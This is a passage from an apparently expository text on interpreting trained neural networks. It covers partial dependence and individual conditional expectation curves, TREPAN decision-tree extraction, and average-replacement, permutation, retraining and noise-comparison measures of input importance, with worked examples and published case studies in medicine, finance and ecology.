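where $x_C^{(n)}$ holds the values of the other inputs in training example $n$. To find one point on the curve for income, for example, one sets every applicant's income to $30,000, leaves everything else about them unchanged, runs the network on all of them and averages the outputs. Repeating this at $40,000, $50,000 and so on gives the rest of the curve.

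Averaging the network's outputs over the examples can give a different result from running it on an average example. Suppose half the examples have $x_1=0$ and half have $x_1=1$, and the function is $\sigma(10x_1+2x_2-5)$. Sweeping $x_2$ from 0 to 1 with $x_1$ held at its average of 0.5 raises the output by 0.38. The partial dependence curve rises by only 0.02, because $x_2$ barely changes the output for either group. The sweep is misleading here because it describes an example halfway between the two groups, where there is no data.

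Friedman compares partial dependence with the simpler method of averaging the model's outputs over the real examples at each value of $x_S$. If a network uses only income, and homeowners tend to earn more, its average output will be higher for real homeowners than for real renters. A plot of those averages would wrongly suggest that owning a home raises the network's output. The partial dependence on ownership is correctly flat, because the calculation runs the network on every applicant twice, once as an owner and once as a renter. However, some of the resulting combinations of inputs are unlikely or impossible.

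Partial dependence works perfectly when the chosen input simply adds something to the output. If $f=g(x_S)+h(x_C)$, the average is

$$\bar f_S(x_S)=g(x_S)+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}h\bigl(x_C^{(n)}\bigr)$$

The second term is a constant, so the curve has the shape of $g$. If the two parts multiply, with $f=g(x_S)\,h(x_C)$, the curve is $g$ times the average of $h$. Friedman concludes that partial dependence gives a complete description in both cases, but for multiplication it fails if the average of $h$ is zero.

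### How averaging hides an interaction

The simplest example is $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$, with both inputs independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The partial dependence on $x_1$ is

$$\bar f_1(x_1)=\int_{-1}^{1}x_1x_2\cdot\tfrac12\,dx_2=0$$

The curve is flat at zero, and by symmetry so is the curve for $x_2$. The two inputs together determine the output completely, but neither plot shows any effect. When $x_2=1$, the output is $x_1$, so its response curve has a slope of 1. When $x_2=-1$, the slope is −1, and the two slopes cancel in the average.

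The older methods also fail on this function. A sweep of $x_1$ with $x_2$ held at its average of 0 gives an output of 0 throughout. The profile method would set $x_2$ to about −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the median of the five outputs would be 0 at every value of $x_1$. The root mean square sensitivity to $x_1$ is 0.58, which shows that $x_1$ matters but not that its effect depends on $x_2$.

A moderate slope can mislead more easily than a flat curve, which at least looks suspicious for an input that ought to matter. If $x_2$ runs from 0 to 1 instead, the averaged curve for $x_1$ is a straight line with a slope of ½, as it would be if $x_1$ always had the same modest effect. The actual slope varies from 0 to 1, depending on $x_2$.

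One remedy is to vary two inputs at once. Duh, Walker and Ayanian (1998) did this in the *American Journal of Epidemiology* with data from a case-control study, which compares people who have a disease with people who don't. They used two strong predictors of the disease as the only inputs and mapped which regions of the plane the network assigned to each group. A network without hidden units can only divide the plane with a straight line, because its output crosses a threshold of 0.5 exactly where

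$$w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\theta=0$$

Hidden units allowed the boundary between cases and controls to curve, but three were not enough to separate the two groups completely. Duh and colleagues suggested that five may have been the best number, but at the risk of overfitting, in which a network learns chance patterns in its training data.

With only two inputs, such a map shows everything the network does, because there are no other inputs to hold fixed or average over. For $x_1x_2$, it would show positive outputs in two opposite corners of the square and negative outputs in the other two, a pattern that the separate curves miss. Duh and colleagues speculated that networks would be useful in epidemiology for pattern recognition and complicated classification, and less suitable where distinct predictors have distinct effects. But response curves are easy to read when predictors have distinct effects,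 so on this view the curves would be clearest for the problems least suited to networks.

Partial dependence extends to two inputs by putting both into $x_S$. Friedman modelled the titanium content of 13,317 garnets from the concentrations of other chemicals and the kind of region the rock came from. He built his model from decision trees, but the plot would work the same way for a neural network. The plot showed that gallium had very little effect on the prediction when zirconium was at its lowest, and a growing effect as zirconium increased. The same was true with the two elements swapped.

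Someone still has to choose which pair of inputs to examine. Twelve inputs make 66 pairs, and even examining all of them can miss an interaction among three inputs. For example, the function $x_1x_2x_3$ has a flat partial dependence for every pair when all three inputs are uniform between −1 and 1.

### Plotting the curves separately

The other remedy is to look at separate curves without averaging them. Friedman suggests picking a few training examples at random, drawing the response curve with the other inputs set to each example's values, and comparing these curves with the average. Several years earlier, Lek and colleagues had calculated five separate curves for each input and then reduced them to a median.

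In *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013), Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues turned the idea into a standard plot with one curve for each observation, called an individual conditional expectation curve. The average of these curves is the partial dependence curve. For $x_1x_2$, the curves are straight lines through the origin with slopes from −1 to 1. If the chosen input doesn't interact with the others, the curves are parallel, so curves that cross or spread apart are a sign of an interaction.

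The fan shows that the effect of $x_1$ depends on other inputs, but not which ones. To find out, one can colour each line by the value of another input. For this function, the colour would change smoothly from one side of the fan to the other. With a dozen inputs, each plot has eleven colourings to try, and a few hundred curves may be too crowded to read.

Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, propose a compromise between one average and hundreds of curves. They measure how much the prediction changes when an input increases by a fixed step, use a decision tree to divide the examples into groups with similar changes, and average the changes within each group. Dividing the product example at $x_2=0$ would give two groups, with average slopes of ½ and −½. These are much more informative than the single overall average of zero,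 although the slopes within each group still vary from 0 to 1 in size.

These plots are easiest to use when each input means something by itself. In a 2018 survey, Guidotti and colleagues reported that every partial dependence method they covered had been tested on tabular data, in which each column is a separate variable.

### Asking the network for rules

A response curve can cover one or two inputs at a time. Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik at the University of Wisconsin wanted to describe the whole network, and they also did this by running it on made-up inputs. Earlier programs had searched for rules that would account for a network's behaviour. *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1994) treated finding the rules as a learning problem instead. An ordinary learning program has a fixed set of examples, but a program that learns about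 a network can make up any input and get the answer by running the network, which learning theory calls an "oracle". Craven and Shavlik reported that this was more efficient than searching.

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996), then used the same idea to build decision trees with a program called TREPAN. A decision tree classifies an example by a series of tests, each leading to another test or to a final answer. TREPAN needs only the network's answers and the training data, whereas many rule-extraction methods required a particular kind of network or training.

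The program builds the tree as follows.

1. It runs the network on all the training examples and replaces their true classes with the network's answers. From then on it is learning to predict the network, mistakes included.
2. It starts with a tree that has a single node and no tests. At each stage it expands the node where there is most to gain. The score of a node is the share of inputs that reach it, multiplied by the share of those that the tree classifies differently from the network. A node that 40% of inputs reach, with 20% of them wrong, scores 0.08 and comes before one that 5% reach with half of them wrong, which scores 0.025.
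3. It collects at least 1,000 inputs for that node. If there are too few training examples, it makes up more by drawing each feature at random from the values found in the training data, subject to the tests that lead to the node. It then runs the network on them.
4. It finds the single test that best separates the network's answers and tries to improve it by adding conditions. The result can be an "m-of-n" test, such as "at least two of these three: income above $40,000, owns a home, no missed payments".
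5. It stops expanding a node when it is confident that at least 95% of the inputs reaching it get the same answer from the network. The whole tree stops growing at 15 tests.

In ordinary tree-building programs, each test divides the examples into smaller groups, so at the lower levels of the tree only a handful may be left for choosing the next test. TREPAN avoids this problem by making up enough inputs to have at least 1,000 examples at every node.

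Craven and Shavlik measured both accuracy, how often the tree gives the right answer, and fidelity, how often it gives the same answer as the network. One of their four datasets contained 13 features of 303 heart patients from Cleveland. They trained on nine tenths of the patients and tested on the rest, ten times. They compared the results with those of two programs that learned trees directly from the patient data. C4.5, a popular program, used ordinary tests, while ID2-of-3 also used m-of-n tests.

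| Model | Accuracy | Average number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 84.5% | – |
| TREPAN | 81.8% | 11.8 |
| ID2-of-3 | 74.6% | 15.7 |
| C4.5 | 71.0% | 17.5 |

TREPAN's tree was almost as accurate as the network and much more accurate than the trees learned from the patients alone. The m-of-n tests can explain only part of its advantage over C4.5, since ID2-of-3 used them too. Most of the advantage probably came from using the network to label extra examples. TREPAN's tree also had fewer, though more complicated, tests.

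The tree's fidelity was 94.1%. Two classifiers with these accuracies would agree on only about 72% of yes-or-no cases if their errors were unrelated, so the tree had clearly captured much of what the network did. It still disagreed with the network on about 18 of the 303 patients, and it can't explain the network's answers for them. Even where the two agree, the tree may have tested a different feature that is correlated with the one the network used, and fidelity can't reveal this because it compares only the answers.

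A tree can represent an interaction because each test applies only to the inputs that passed the earlier ones. If a network answers "yes" whenever $x_1x_2$ is positive, a tree can first test whether $x_1$ is positive and then test $x_2$ separately on each branch. But a program that looks for the best single test will have trouble with the first step, because however it divides $x_1$, half the answers on each side are "yes". No test seems to help, for the same reason the partial dependence curve is flat, so chance differences in the sample will decide the first one. The program can recover from a poor choice, since tests of $x_2$ become useful once $x_1$ has been divided, but it may use some of its 15 tests doing so.

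Craven and Shavlik claim that TREPAN scales well to "problems with high-dimensional input spaces". Their largest problem, recognising the parts of DNA that code for proteins, had only 64 features, as many as an eight-by-eight image has pixels. On that problem C4.5 produced a tree with 155 tests, while TREPAN's had 10 and agreed with the network 92.4% of the time. This was a real advance on methods that produced unreadably long lists of rules.

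## What was learned by removing, replacing or shuffling an input?

Sensitivities and response curves describe how a network's output changes with its inputs, whether or not the output is correct. Another way to judge an input is to remove it and measure how much less accurate the network becomes. This requires examples with known answers, such as past borrowers who did or did not repay their loans.

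Let $t_n$ be the correct answer for example $n$, and let $\tilde x^{(n)}$ be the same example with an uninformative value in place of input $i$. The score for input $i$ is the change in the average squared error:

$$S_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Bigl[\bigl(t_n-f(\tilde x^{(n)})\bigr)^2-\bigl(t_n-f(x^{(n)})\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

If the replacement moves the output by $\Delta_n$, the term in the large brackets equals

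$$\Delta_n^2-2\bigl(t_n-f(x^{(n)})\bigr)\Delta_n$$

Unlike the first part, the second can be negative, which happens if the replacement moves the output towards the correct answer. An input can therefore have a large sensitivity and a negative score, for example when the network has learned a chance pattern in that input that worsens its predictions on new examples.

The two kinds of measure also differ for the earlier function $\sigma(10x_1+2x_2-5)$. When the only examples were at (0, 0) and (1, 0), the average sensitivities were 0.066 and 0.013, because the output was saturated at both points. Suppose the correct answers are 0 and 1. Setting $x_1$ to its average of 0.5 is a large enough change to move the output out of saturation. Both outputs become 0.5, and the squared error rises from almost zero to 0.25. Setting $x_2$ to its average changes nothing, since $x_2$ was already 0 in both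 examples, so its score is zero although its sensitivity is 0.013. The scores also don't depend on whether income is in dollars or thousands of dollars, because the replacement value is in the same units.

### Replacing an input with its average

Moody and Utans, in *Principled Architecture Selection for Neural Networks*, applied this idea to Standard & Poor's ratings of company bonds, which run from AAA for the safest to CCC for very risky ones. They had ten financial ratios for each of 196 firms. Their best network had three hidden units and predicted the rating as a number, with each rating category one step, or "notch", apart.

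They replaced each ratio in turn with its average over all the firms, ran the trained network with its weights unchanged, and recorded the rise in error. They then deleted the ratios one after another, starting with the one whose replacement had raised the error least, to see how many the network could do without. They estimated the error on new firms by cross-validation, repeatedly training on four fifths of the data and testing on the rest. This estimated error was lowest after they deleted two ratios.

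Moody and Utans also used a technique that deletes individual weights. Together with removing inputs, this cut the network from 37 weights to 27, and the cross-validation error fell from 1.807 notches to 1.697. The share of firms within two notches of their true rating rose from 84.7% to 87.2%, or five more firms. This improvement is small and probably slightly overstated, because they used the same cross-validation to decide how much to delete. Their aim was better prediction, and they don't name the two ratios they dropped, so the experiment shows that eight ratios were enough but not which ones mattered for a firm's rating.

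Moody (1994), in *Prediction Risk and Architecture Selection for Neural Networks*, explains why an input should be replaced with its average and not with zero. During training, each hidden unit's bias adjusts to the usual size of the unit's inputs. If an input is always close to 100 and has a weight of 0.1, it adds about 10 to the hidden unit's sum, and the bias can compensate. Setting the input to zero removes the 10 but leaves the bias unchanged, which may saturate the unit. The error would then rise even if the input carried no information. Zero is a safe replacement only when the inputs have been scaled to average zero.

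For networks with many inputs, Moody suggests a quicker approximation. It multiplies the derivative of the squared error by the distance from the input's value to its average:

$$\hat S_{in}=\frac{\partial\,(t_n-f(x^{(n)}))^2}{\partial x_i}\,\bigl(\bar x_i-x_i^{(n)}\bigr)$$

Backpropagation can calculate these derivatives for all the inputs at once. But the approximation drops the $\Delta_n^2$ term, and the derivative contains the factor $t_n-f(x^{(n)})$, which is zero wherever the network is exactly right. The approximation is therefore least reliable for the networks that fit their training data best, and if the fit is perfect, every input gets a score of zero on that data.

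Even methods that use a fixed replacement value can perform very differently. Fernández-Redondo and Hernández-Espinosa, in *Influence of Weight-Decay Training in Input Selection Methods*, studied sixteen ways of ranking inputs, including three that set an input to a fixed value. In their earlier comparison, replacement with the average ranked first and another of the three ranked last. On a diabetes dataset, average replacement selected three inputs that gave 77.3% correct answers, while the last-placed method selected seven that gave 69.7%. On heart disease, however, average replacement selected five inputs that gave 76%, while a method based on sensitivities selected five that gave 82.9%.

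### Adding noise or shuffling the values

Replacing an input with its average can produce an unrealistic value, such as 0.6 for home ownership. An alternative is to add random noise to the real values. If an input contributes $w x_i$ to the output of a network that is exactly right without the noise, noise with variance $s^2$ raises the average squared error by $w^2s^2$. The score then depends on how much noise the investigator adds, much as a finite difference over a curved function depends on the size of the change in the input.

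Shuffling avoids this choice by randomly reassigning the values of one input, so that each applicant receives another applicant's income. The overall distribution of incomes stays the same, but the incomes are no longer related to the applicants' other details or outcomes. The resulting rise in error is the input's permutation importance. Because the result of a single shuffle depends on chance, it's sensible to average several.

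In *Random Forests* (2001), Breiman used shuffling to study a model made of many decision trees that vote on the answer. Each tree is trained on a random sample of the examples, so the examples left out can serve as its test set. Breiman shuffled the values of one input among these left-out examples, ran them through the tree, and repeated this for every tree. He then counted the votes and calculated the percentage rise in the error rate. The trees stayed the same throughout, and the same steps work with a neural network and a set of test examples.

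One of his datasets contained 16 yes-or-no votes by each of 435 members of Congress, and the task was to predict their party. Shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error rate. A new forest that used only that vote had an error rate of 4.3%, about the same as with all 16. Shuffling had correctly found an input that was almost sufficient by itself. But the tripled error rate was still only about 13%, far better than guessing, so the other votes must also have contained much of the information about party.

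The results for diabetes were less straightforward. Shuffling made variable 2 by far the most important, followed by variables 8 and 6. Breiman then trained new forests on selected variables:

| Variables used | Error rate |
|---|---|
| All | 23.1% |
| 2 only | 29.7% |
| 2 and 8 | 29.4% |
| 2 and 6 | 26.4% |

Adding variable 6 to variable 2 closed half the gap in error between variable 2 alone and the full set, while adding variable 8 made almost no difference. Breiman attributes this to variable 8 carrying some of the same information as variable 2. The original forest used both, so shuffling either one made its predictions less accurate, but a new forest that already has variable 2 gains little from variable 8.

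### Deleting an input and training again

Breiman's new forests measured how well a model can do if it never has the input, which shuffling can't measure. Moody and Utans had also retrained their network after deleting inputs, but they chose which inputs to delete using scores from the network that still had them. A more direct method is to temporarily delete each input, retrain the network without it, and then compare the errors. Romero and Sopena (2008), in *Performing Feature Selection With Multilayer Perceptrons*, found that this extra retraining significantly improved the selection of inputs. They note that people had rarely used the idea, even though it was intuitive.

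Removing inputs and retraining the network takes far more computation than replacing inputs with their averages. Starting with 48 inputs and deleting one per round until one is left takes 1,175 retrainings, if every remaining input gets its own trial in each round. Trying every possible subset would take about 281 trillion. Replacing each of the 48 inputs with its average in turn takes only 48 extra runs through the data and no retraining.

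Utans, Moody and colleagues (1995) forecast American industrial production a year ahead, with 480 months of data and 48 possible inputs. They used average replacement to decide the order in which to delete inputs, removed 35 of them, and cut the network from 151 weights to 46. The smaller network predicted the test months better than the one with all 48 inputs.

The 48 inputs were original and filtered versions of only about ten economic series, so many of them must have overlapped. Thirteen inputs were enough for this forecast, but some of the 35 that Utans and colleagues removed as "irrelevant" may have been just as informative as the ones they kept. The test was also easier than real forecasting, because the test months were a random selection from the same 40 years as the training months, and most of them had training months close by.

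### What happens with two identical inputs

The effect of overlapping information is easiest to see with two inputs that are exact copies. Let $x_1=x_2=x$, where $x$ has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The correct answer is also $x$, and the network averages its two inputs:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\frac{x_1+x_2}{2}$$

The network is always right, so its error is zero before anyone interferes with it.

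| Change | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Set $x_1$ to its average | 0.25 |
| Shuffle $x_1$ | 0.5 |
| Delete $x_1$ and retrain | 0 |
| Delete both and retrain | 1 |

Setting $x_1$ to 0 halves the output. The error is $(x/2)^2$, which averages 0.25. The existing network would have this average error if $x_1$ were missing and somebody filled in its average.

Shuffling replaces the value $x$ of $x_1$ with the value $x'$ from another example, so the error becomes $((x'-x)/2)^2$. The difference between two unrelated values with variance 1 has variance 2, so the average error is a quarter of that, or 0.5. This is the loss if somebody mixed up the records for $x_1$, and it is larger than the loss from average replacement because wrong information does more harm than missing information. For any input with a linear effect in a network that is otherwise exactly right, shuffling gives twice the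 score of average replacement, so the two scores aren't interchangeable.

After $x_1$ is removed, a new network can copy $x_2$ and make no errors, so it doesn't need $x_1$. This is useful to know if $x_1$ is expensive to measure. The old network did use $x_1$, however, with a sensitivity of 0.5. Without either input, the best a network can do is always answer 0, which gives an error of 1. Only this error measures the information that the two inputs share.

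Testing one input at a time is therefore misleading when inputs overlap. With retraining, both copies score zero, but deleting both loses the information they carry. The safe procedure is to delete one and recalculate the scores. The remaining copy then scores 1.

Overlap can also distort a ranking. Suppose the correct answer is $x+z$, where $z$ is an unrelated third input with a variance of 0.36, and the network calculates $(x_1+x_2)/2+z$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are copies of $x$. Replacing each input with its average gives scores of 0.25 for $x_1$, 0.25 for $x_2$ and 0.36 for $z$, so $z$ ranks first. Yet replacing both copies of $x$ together would give a score of 1, nearly three times that of $z$. With ten copies instead of two, each would score just 0.01. This is a concern for data such as brain scans, where neighbouring voxels often have similar values.

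The scores also depend on how the network weights the copies. A network that calculates $2x_1-x_2$ is just as accurate on the original task, but average replacement gives $x_1$ a score of 4 and $x_2$ a score of 1. For a network that uses only $x_1$, the scores are 1 and 0. All these networks fit the data equally well, so the starting weights can determine which input looks important, as they probably did for Takenaga and colleagues' digit features.

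Moody acknowledges that average replacement neglects correlations between inputs. He suggests transforming the inputs into uncorrelated combinations and testing those. For the two copies, the combinations would be proportional to $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$. The second is always zero, so the network can do without it, and replacing the first with its average gives an error of 1. This solves the problem of the duplicates, but a combination of a dozen financial ratios is harder to interpret than a single ratio, and calculating it still requires all the original measurements.

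Another solution is to replace inputs in pairs and compare the result with their separate scores. The copies score 0.25 each but 1 together, which is more than the sum of their separate scores. When inputs interact, the joint score can instead be less than the sum. For example, if the correct answer and the network's output are both $x_1x_2$, and the two inputs are independent with average 0 and variance 1, replacing either input with its average raises the error by 1, and so does replacing both. Average replacement therefore detects both inputs, even though their partial dependence curves were flat, but the joint test is needed to show that they work together.

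### Comparing an input with noise

In *Feature and Model Selection in Feedforward Neural Networks*, Steppe (1994) turned Belue and Bauer's noise input into a statistical test for deciding which inputs to keep. She used the average absolute sensitivity as the score, but the test would work with other scores. The noise input is necessary because even useless inputs have sensitivities above zero, by an amount that varies from problem to problem.

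The test works as follows.

1. Add an input of random numbers between 0 and 1 to the data.
2. Train a network and calculate the score of every input, including the noise.
3. Repeat this at least ten times with new starting weights and a new random division of the data.
4. In each network, subtract the noise input's score from the score of each real input.
5. For each real input, calculate the average difference $\bar D_i$ and the standard deviation $s_i$ of the differences over the $R$ networks, and from these

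$$t_i=\frac{\bar D_i}{s_i/\sqrt{R}}$$

6. Keep the input if $t_i$ is above a critical value. Delete the rest and retrain.

The subtraction takes place within each network because the scores of two inputs in the same network are not independent. Testing many useless inputs also makes it more likely that one will pass by luck, so Steppe sets the critical value by dividing the acceptable chance of a false positive equally among the tests.

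Steppe first tried it on the XOR ("exclusive or") problem, where the answer is yes if exactly one of two inputs is high. Neither input predicts the answer by itself, so a method that tested each one separately would reject both. She added five noise inputs, using one as the baseline and treating the other four as if they might be useful. She trained 38 networks and kept the 30 that misclassified at most 7% of the training examples.

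| Input | Average score | $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 2.055 | 31.3 |
| $y$ | 2.149 | 44.1 |
| Four noise inputs | 0.128 to 0.151 | −1.57 to 0.58 |

The critical value was 2.756, so the test kept the two real inputs and rejected all the noise inputs. The results were the same with 10 networks and with 100. Accuracy generally improved as Steppe deleted the noise inputs one by one, and it fell sharply only when she deleted $x$.

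Training many networks was important. Steppe also tried a test by White that uses a single network to check whether all the weights leaving an input could really be zero. Applied separately to the same 30 networks, the test kept $x$ in only 25 and $y$ in 22, and it kept a noise input seven times. But averaging its results over all 30 networks separated the real inputs from the noise.

The noise test also gave a plausible result on real data from 281 firings of armour-piercing projectiles. It kept the projectile's speed, the angle of impact and the thickness of the panel, but rejected the projectile's mass, which scored almost the same as the noise. Without the mass and noise inputs, the error rate varied less from one network to another.

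An input can pass the test even if the network doesn't need it. In a third problem, all nine features measured on infrared images passed. Yet Steppe could delete the noise and the two lowest-scoring features without significantly changing accuracy, and accuracy didn't fall significantly until the sixth deletion. She attributes this partly to correlations between the features.

The number of networks also affects $t$. Maximum brightness, the weakest of the nine features, had a $t$ of 3.02 with 10 networks and 5.37 with 30. The $\sqrt{R}$ in the formula would produce about that increase even if the feature were no more useful. With enough networks, an input will pass even if its average score is only slightly above that of the noise.

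## How well did the methods work with a few dozen inputs?

William Baxt spent several years in the early 1990s studying a network that diagnosed heart attacks from 20 clinical inputs. In *A neural network trained to identify the presence of myocardial infarction* (1993), he took 706 cases of patients with chest pain, changed one input at a time and recorded how far the output moved. For 8 of the 20 inputs, the effects fell into two clusters. Each of these inputs affected the output much more for some patients than for others, so its average effect lay between the clusters and described few patients well.

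Baxt took this as a sign that the network had learned non-linear relationships between the inputs. He also trained a linear network on the same cases. It made 21 errors on 350 test cases, while the non-linear network made 9. If the two networks never misdiagnosed the same patient, a difference this large would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. If they shared any errors, that probability would be lower.

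The clusters alone are weaker evidence. They can appear even in a network with no hidden units if the output passes through a sigmoid, as was usual. Suppose a finding always adds 2 to the sum entering the sigmoid. In a borderline patient, whose sum is −1 without the finding, the output rises from 0.27 to 0.73. In a patient whose sum is −5, it rises only from 0.01 to 0.05, because the sigmoid is nearly flat there. Measuring the change in the sum instead of the output would separate this effect from a real interaction.

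In a follow-up, *A Neural Network Trained to Identify the Presence of Myocardial Infarction*, Baxt (1994) looked at which patients fell into each cluster. The values of the other inputs determined the cluster, and some of the combinations contradicted what doctors had learned about the signs of a heart attack. Baxt suggests that the network may have been so accurate because it used these unfamiliar associations. That is possible, but high overall accuracy doesn't confirm any particular association. The network could have diagnosed most patients correctly from the conventional signs and been wrong about the unusual ones. A better test would be its accuracy on new patients for whom the unfamiliar association changes the diagnosis.

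An average effect also depends on which patients happened to be in the data. Baxt and White (1995) used the bootstrap, a standard statistical method, to estimate this uncertainty in *Bootstrapping Confidence Intervals for Clinical Input Variable Effects in a Network*. The bootstrap draws a new dataset of the same size at random, with replacement, from the original one, so some patients appear more than once and about 37% don't appear at all. It then recalculates the effect and repeats both steps many times. The middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. This interval reflects differences between networks as well as the choice of patients only if the investigator retrains the network on every new dataset. Otherwise, it may be too narrow.

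### A network and a regression that disagreed

Ohno-Machado and Bialek (1998) complained in *Diagnosing Breast Cancer from FNAs* that attempts to rank inputs in medicine had usually ignored interactions. They cited Baxt's first analysis of his network, from 1992, but the complaint doesn't fit his later work, which largely examined how the effect of one finding depended on the others.

They tested a measure based on the weights by comparing it with logistic regression, a statistical model equivalent to a network without hidden units. Their data came from 687 samples of cells that doctors had drawn from breast lumps with a fine needle. Each sample had scores from 1 to 10 for nine features, and the task was to tell malignant samples from benign ones. The network had five hidden units, and its measure of relevance was the input's share of the squared weights:

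$$R_i=\frac{\sum_j w_{ji}^2}{\sum_m\sum_j w_{jm}^2}$$

Ohno-Machado and Bialek repeatedly removed the least significant feature from the regression and refitted it, stopping when another removal would have made the fit significantly worse. This left six features. They expected the network and the regression to rely most on roughly the same features, because the two models predicted about equally well.

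The second column of the table below shows how much each feature improved the fit of a regression that used no other feature. The next two columns give the feature's share of the squared weights, first averaged over 30 training runs and then in the final network.

| Feature | Improvement in fit, alone | Share of weights, 30 runs | Share of weights, final network | Kept by the regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
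| Uniformity of cell size | 416 | 22% | 34% | No |
| Uniformity of cell shape | 398 | 10% | 6% | Yes |
| Bare nuclei | 348 | 21% | 17% | Yes |
| Bland chromatin | 334 | 9% | 11% | Yes |
| Clump thickness | 276 | 6% | 6% | Yes |
| Marginal adhesion | 268 | 6% | 4% | Yes |
| Normal nucleoli | 267 | 8% | 8% | No |
| Epithelial cell size | 253 | 13% | 12% | No |
| Mitoses | 104 | 5% | 1% | Yes |

Uniformity of cell size ranked first by its weights, but it was the second feature the regression dropped. The regression kept mitoses, or dividing cells, which ranked last by weights but which an independent pathologist considered particularly important. Ohno-Machado and Bialek concluded that the weight-based measure was a poor guide to a feature's importance.

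The measure is crude because it ignores both the weights leading to the output and the slopes of the hidden units, but the regression doesn't show that it was wrong about the network. Uniformity of cell size was the best single predictor but added little once the other features were known, so it must have overlapped with them. A network can rely heavily on such a feature even if a regression does just as well without it.

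Mitoses may be the opposite case, a feature that matters a great deal when present but rarely varies. When each feature was tested alone, an extra point for mitoses had a larger effect than an extra point for clump thickness (1.22 against 0.87 on the regression's scale), but mitoses improved the fit much less.

### Testing the methods against a known answer

Ecologists had a similar dispute, but about which method to use. Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek applied seven methods to a network that predicted the density of trout spawning sites from habitat features in *Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables* (2003). They preferred derivatives, which gave the most complete results, followed by the profile method, which also showed the shape of each effect. Perturbing the inputs and reading the weights both ranked the inputs well, but the rankings were unstable. Removing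 an input's weights from the trained network and fixing inputs at their averages gave exactly the same results, but neither showed the contributions clearly enough. The classical stepwise method, which adds or eliminates inputs one at a time and tracks the resulting change in error, came last.

Julian Olden, Michael Joy and Russell Death objected that nobody knew the true importance of the variables in the trout data. In *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, they repeated the comparison on simulated data, for which they had set the relationships themselves. The best method was essentially Yoon's signed sum of weight products, which NeuralNetTools' *olden* function also calculates:

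$$C_{ik}=\sum_{j=1}^{J} w_{ji}v_{jk}$$

The average similarity between its ranking and the true one was 0.92, compared with 0.28 to 0.74 for the other methods. It was also the only method that consistently ranked all the variables correctly. The others identified only the first few important variables or none.

The two studies reached different rankings partly because they could measure different things. If two methods disagree about the trout, the data can't show which one is wrong, so Gevrey and colleagues judged whether a method's results were complete, clear and stable. Checking stability reveals some errors, because two different rankings of the same variables can't both be right, but a method can also give the same wrong answer every time. In a simulation, the investigator knows the correct ranking. For example, if the data come from $Y=3X_1+2X_2+X_3$, with all three inputs independent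 and on the same scale, $X_1$ should rank first. If a method doesn't rank it first, either the method is wrong or the network hasn't learned the relationship correctly.

That last possibility limits what a simulation can show about a method, because the known answer describes the data and not the network. Klimasauskas's network, for example, had learned to respond to a noise input near its decision borders. A method that correctly reported this response would score worse when compared with the true relationship. Testing the method alone would require a network whose own behaviour is known, such as one with weights chosen by hand.

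The result also depends on which relationships the investigator simulates. If the weights into the hidden units are small, all the hidden values stay close to 0.5, where the slope of the sigmoid is about 1/4. The exact derivative then simplifies to

$$\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{f_k(1-f_k)}{4}\,C_{ik}$$

The fraction is the same for every input, so the signed sum ranks the inputs in the same order as their sensitivities. This approximation fails once the hidden units begin to saturate, and they must leave the middle of their range to represent an interaction or an effect that rises and then falls. This is why the signed sum missed the effect of input 1 in the tiny network described at the beginning. A different method could perform best in a simulation with many such interactions.

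A later simulation, in *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance* (Kemp, Zaradic and Hansen, 2007), included non-linear as well as linear relationships, and inputs that were correlated with each other. The method randomized the inputs one after another. On these problems it ranked the inputs correctly every time and did at least as well as the signed weights, even though it ignores the weights and assumes nothing about how the network is built.

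Even after the simulations, researchers still compared methods on real data. Dedecker, Goethals and colleagues (2005), including Gevrey and Lek, compared four of the seven methods using data on the abundance of a small freshwater crustacean in rivers. The true importance of each variable was again unknown.

### More than one kind of importance

Some disagreements would remain even with a perfect network and unlimited data, because the methods answer different questions. Suppose that a network predicts a patient's risk by adding up separate effects. A rare sign, present in 1% of patients, raises the predicted risk by 0.8. A common symptom, present in half of them, raises it by 0.2. The rare sign has four times the effect when it is present. But replacing an input with its average raises the squared error by the square of its effect times its variance, if the predictions were otherwise exact:

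$$0.8^2\times 0.01\times 0.99=0.0063,\qquad 0.2^2\times 0.5\times 0.5=0.0100$$

By this measure, the common symptom is more important. A doctor treating someone with the rare sign would want the first answer, while a hospital choosing which question to put on every patient's form might want the second.

Deleting an input and training again answers yet another question. Egmont-Petersen, Talmon and colleagues (1998), in *Assessing the importance of features for multi-layer perceptrons*, proved a relationship between this and their own measures, which estimate how a feature contributes to the performance of an existing network. The accuracy that their measures imply without the feature is never higher than the accuracy that a rebuilt classifier could reach:

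$$A_{\text{existing network, without } i}\;\le\;A_{\text{rebuilt, without } i}$$

A good enough new classifier, trained without the feature, could always imitate the old one with the feature neutralised, so it need not do worse. A feature is therefore safe to drop if neutralising it barely hurts performance. But it may be unnecessary even if neutralising it hurts performance a lot, as with the duplicate inputs in the earlier example.

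### Different weights, same answers

Another source of disagreement is that two networks can behave alike with different weights. On a SAS statistical software forum, a user called rboire asked about using a network's weights to rank its inputs. Wendy Czika of SAS replied that the company didn't generally advise this, because completely different sets of weights can produce the same model.

A yes-or-no input shows how large the problem can be. Suppose that it feeds a single hidden unit with weight $w$, and the hidden unit feeds the output with weight $v$. Changing the input from 0 to 1 changes the sum arriving at the output by

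$$v\left(\sigma(w)-\tfrac12\right)$$

This equals 1 if $w=1$ and $v=4.33$, and also if $w=10$ and $v=2.00$. With a suitable bias, the two networks give identical answers to every possible example, because the input has no values between 0 and 1. The measures nevertheless differ:

| Measure | $w=1$, $v=4.33$ | $w=10$, $v=2.00$ |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the sum when the input goes from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
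| Signed product of the weights | 4.3 | 20 |
| Average slope of the sum at 0 and 1 | 0.97 | 2.5 |

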